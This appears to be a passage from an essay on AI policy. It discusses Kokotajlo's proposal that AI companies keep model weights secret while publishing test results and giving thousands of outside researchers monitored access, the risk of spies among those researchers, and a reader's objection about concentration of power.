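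Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their model weights secret but little else. They would publish their best internal test results and a document explaining why they didn't think they were endangering the public, and their employees would be free to criticise it online. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. He thought this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

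At the Los Alamos rate, ten thousand people would include about five new spies a year. That would be intolerable if the spies could copy the weights, but under this plan they could only send questions to the model. They could still misuse the answers, or collect enough of them to train an imitation, so companies would have to restrict the most dangerous abilities even for these researchers. Spies could also report what the model could do, but by then the company would have published that itself. METR's access to Anthropic follows the same idea, with a few evaluators instead of ten thousand researchers.

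A reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that openness would prevent a few people from gaining enormous power. The reader argued that developers would control an AGI they kept secret, and that the President would control it if they told the President. If they told everyone, either the government would take over anyway or the public would try to decide through political institutions that the reader thought incapable of expressing what people want. This is a serious objection to the hope that publicity would spread power, but it hardly affects the argument about safety, because ten thousand researchers might find a flaw that a few dozen employees had missed, whoever controlled the AI.
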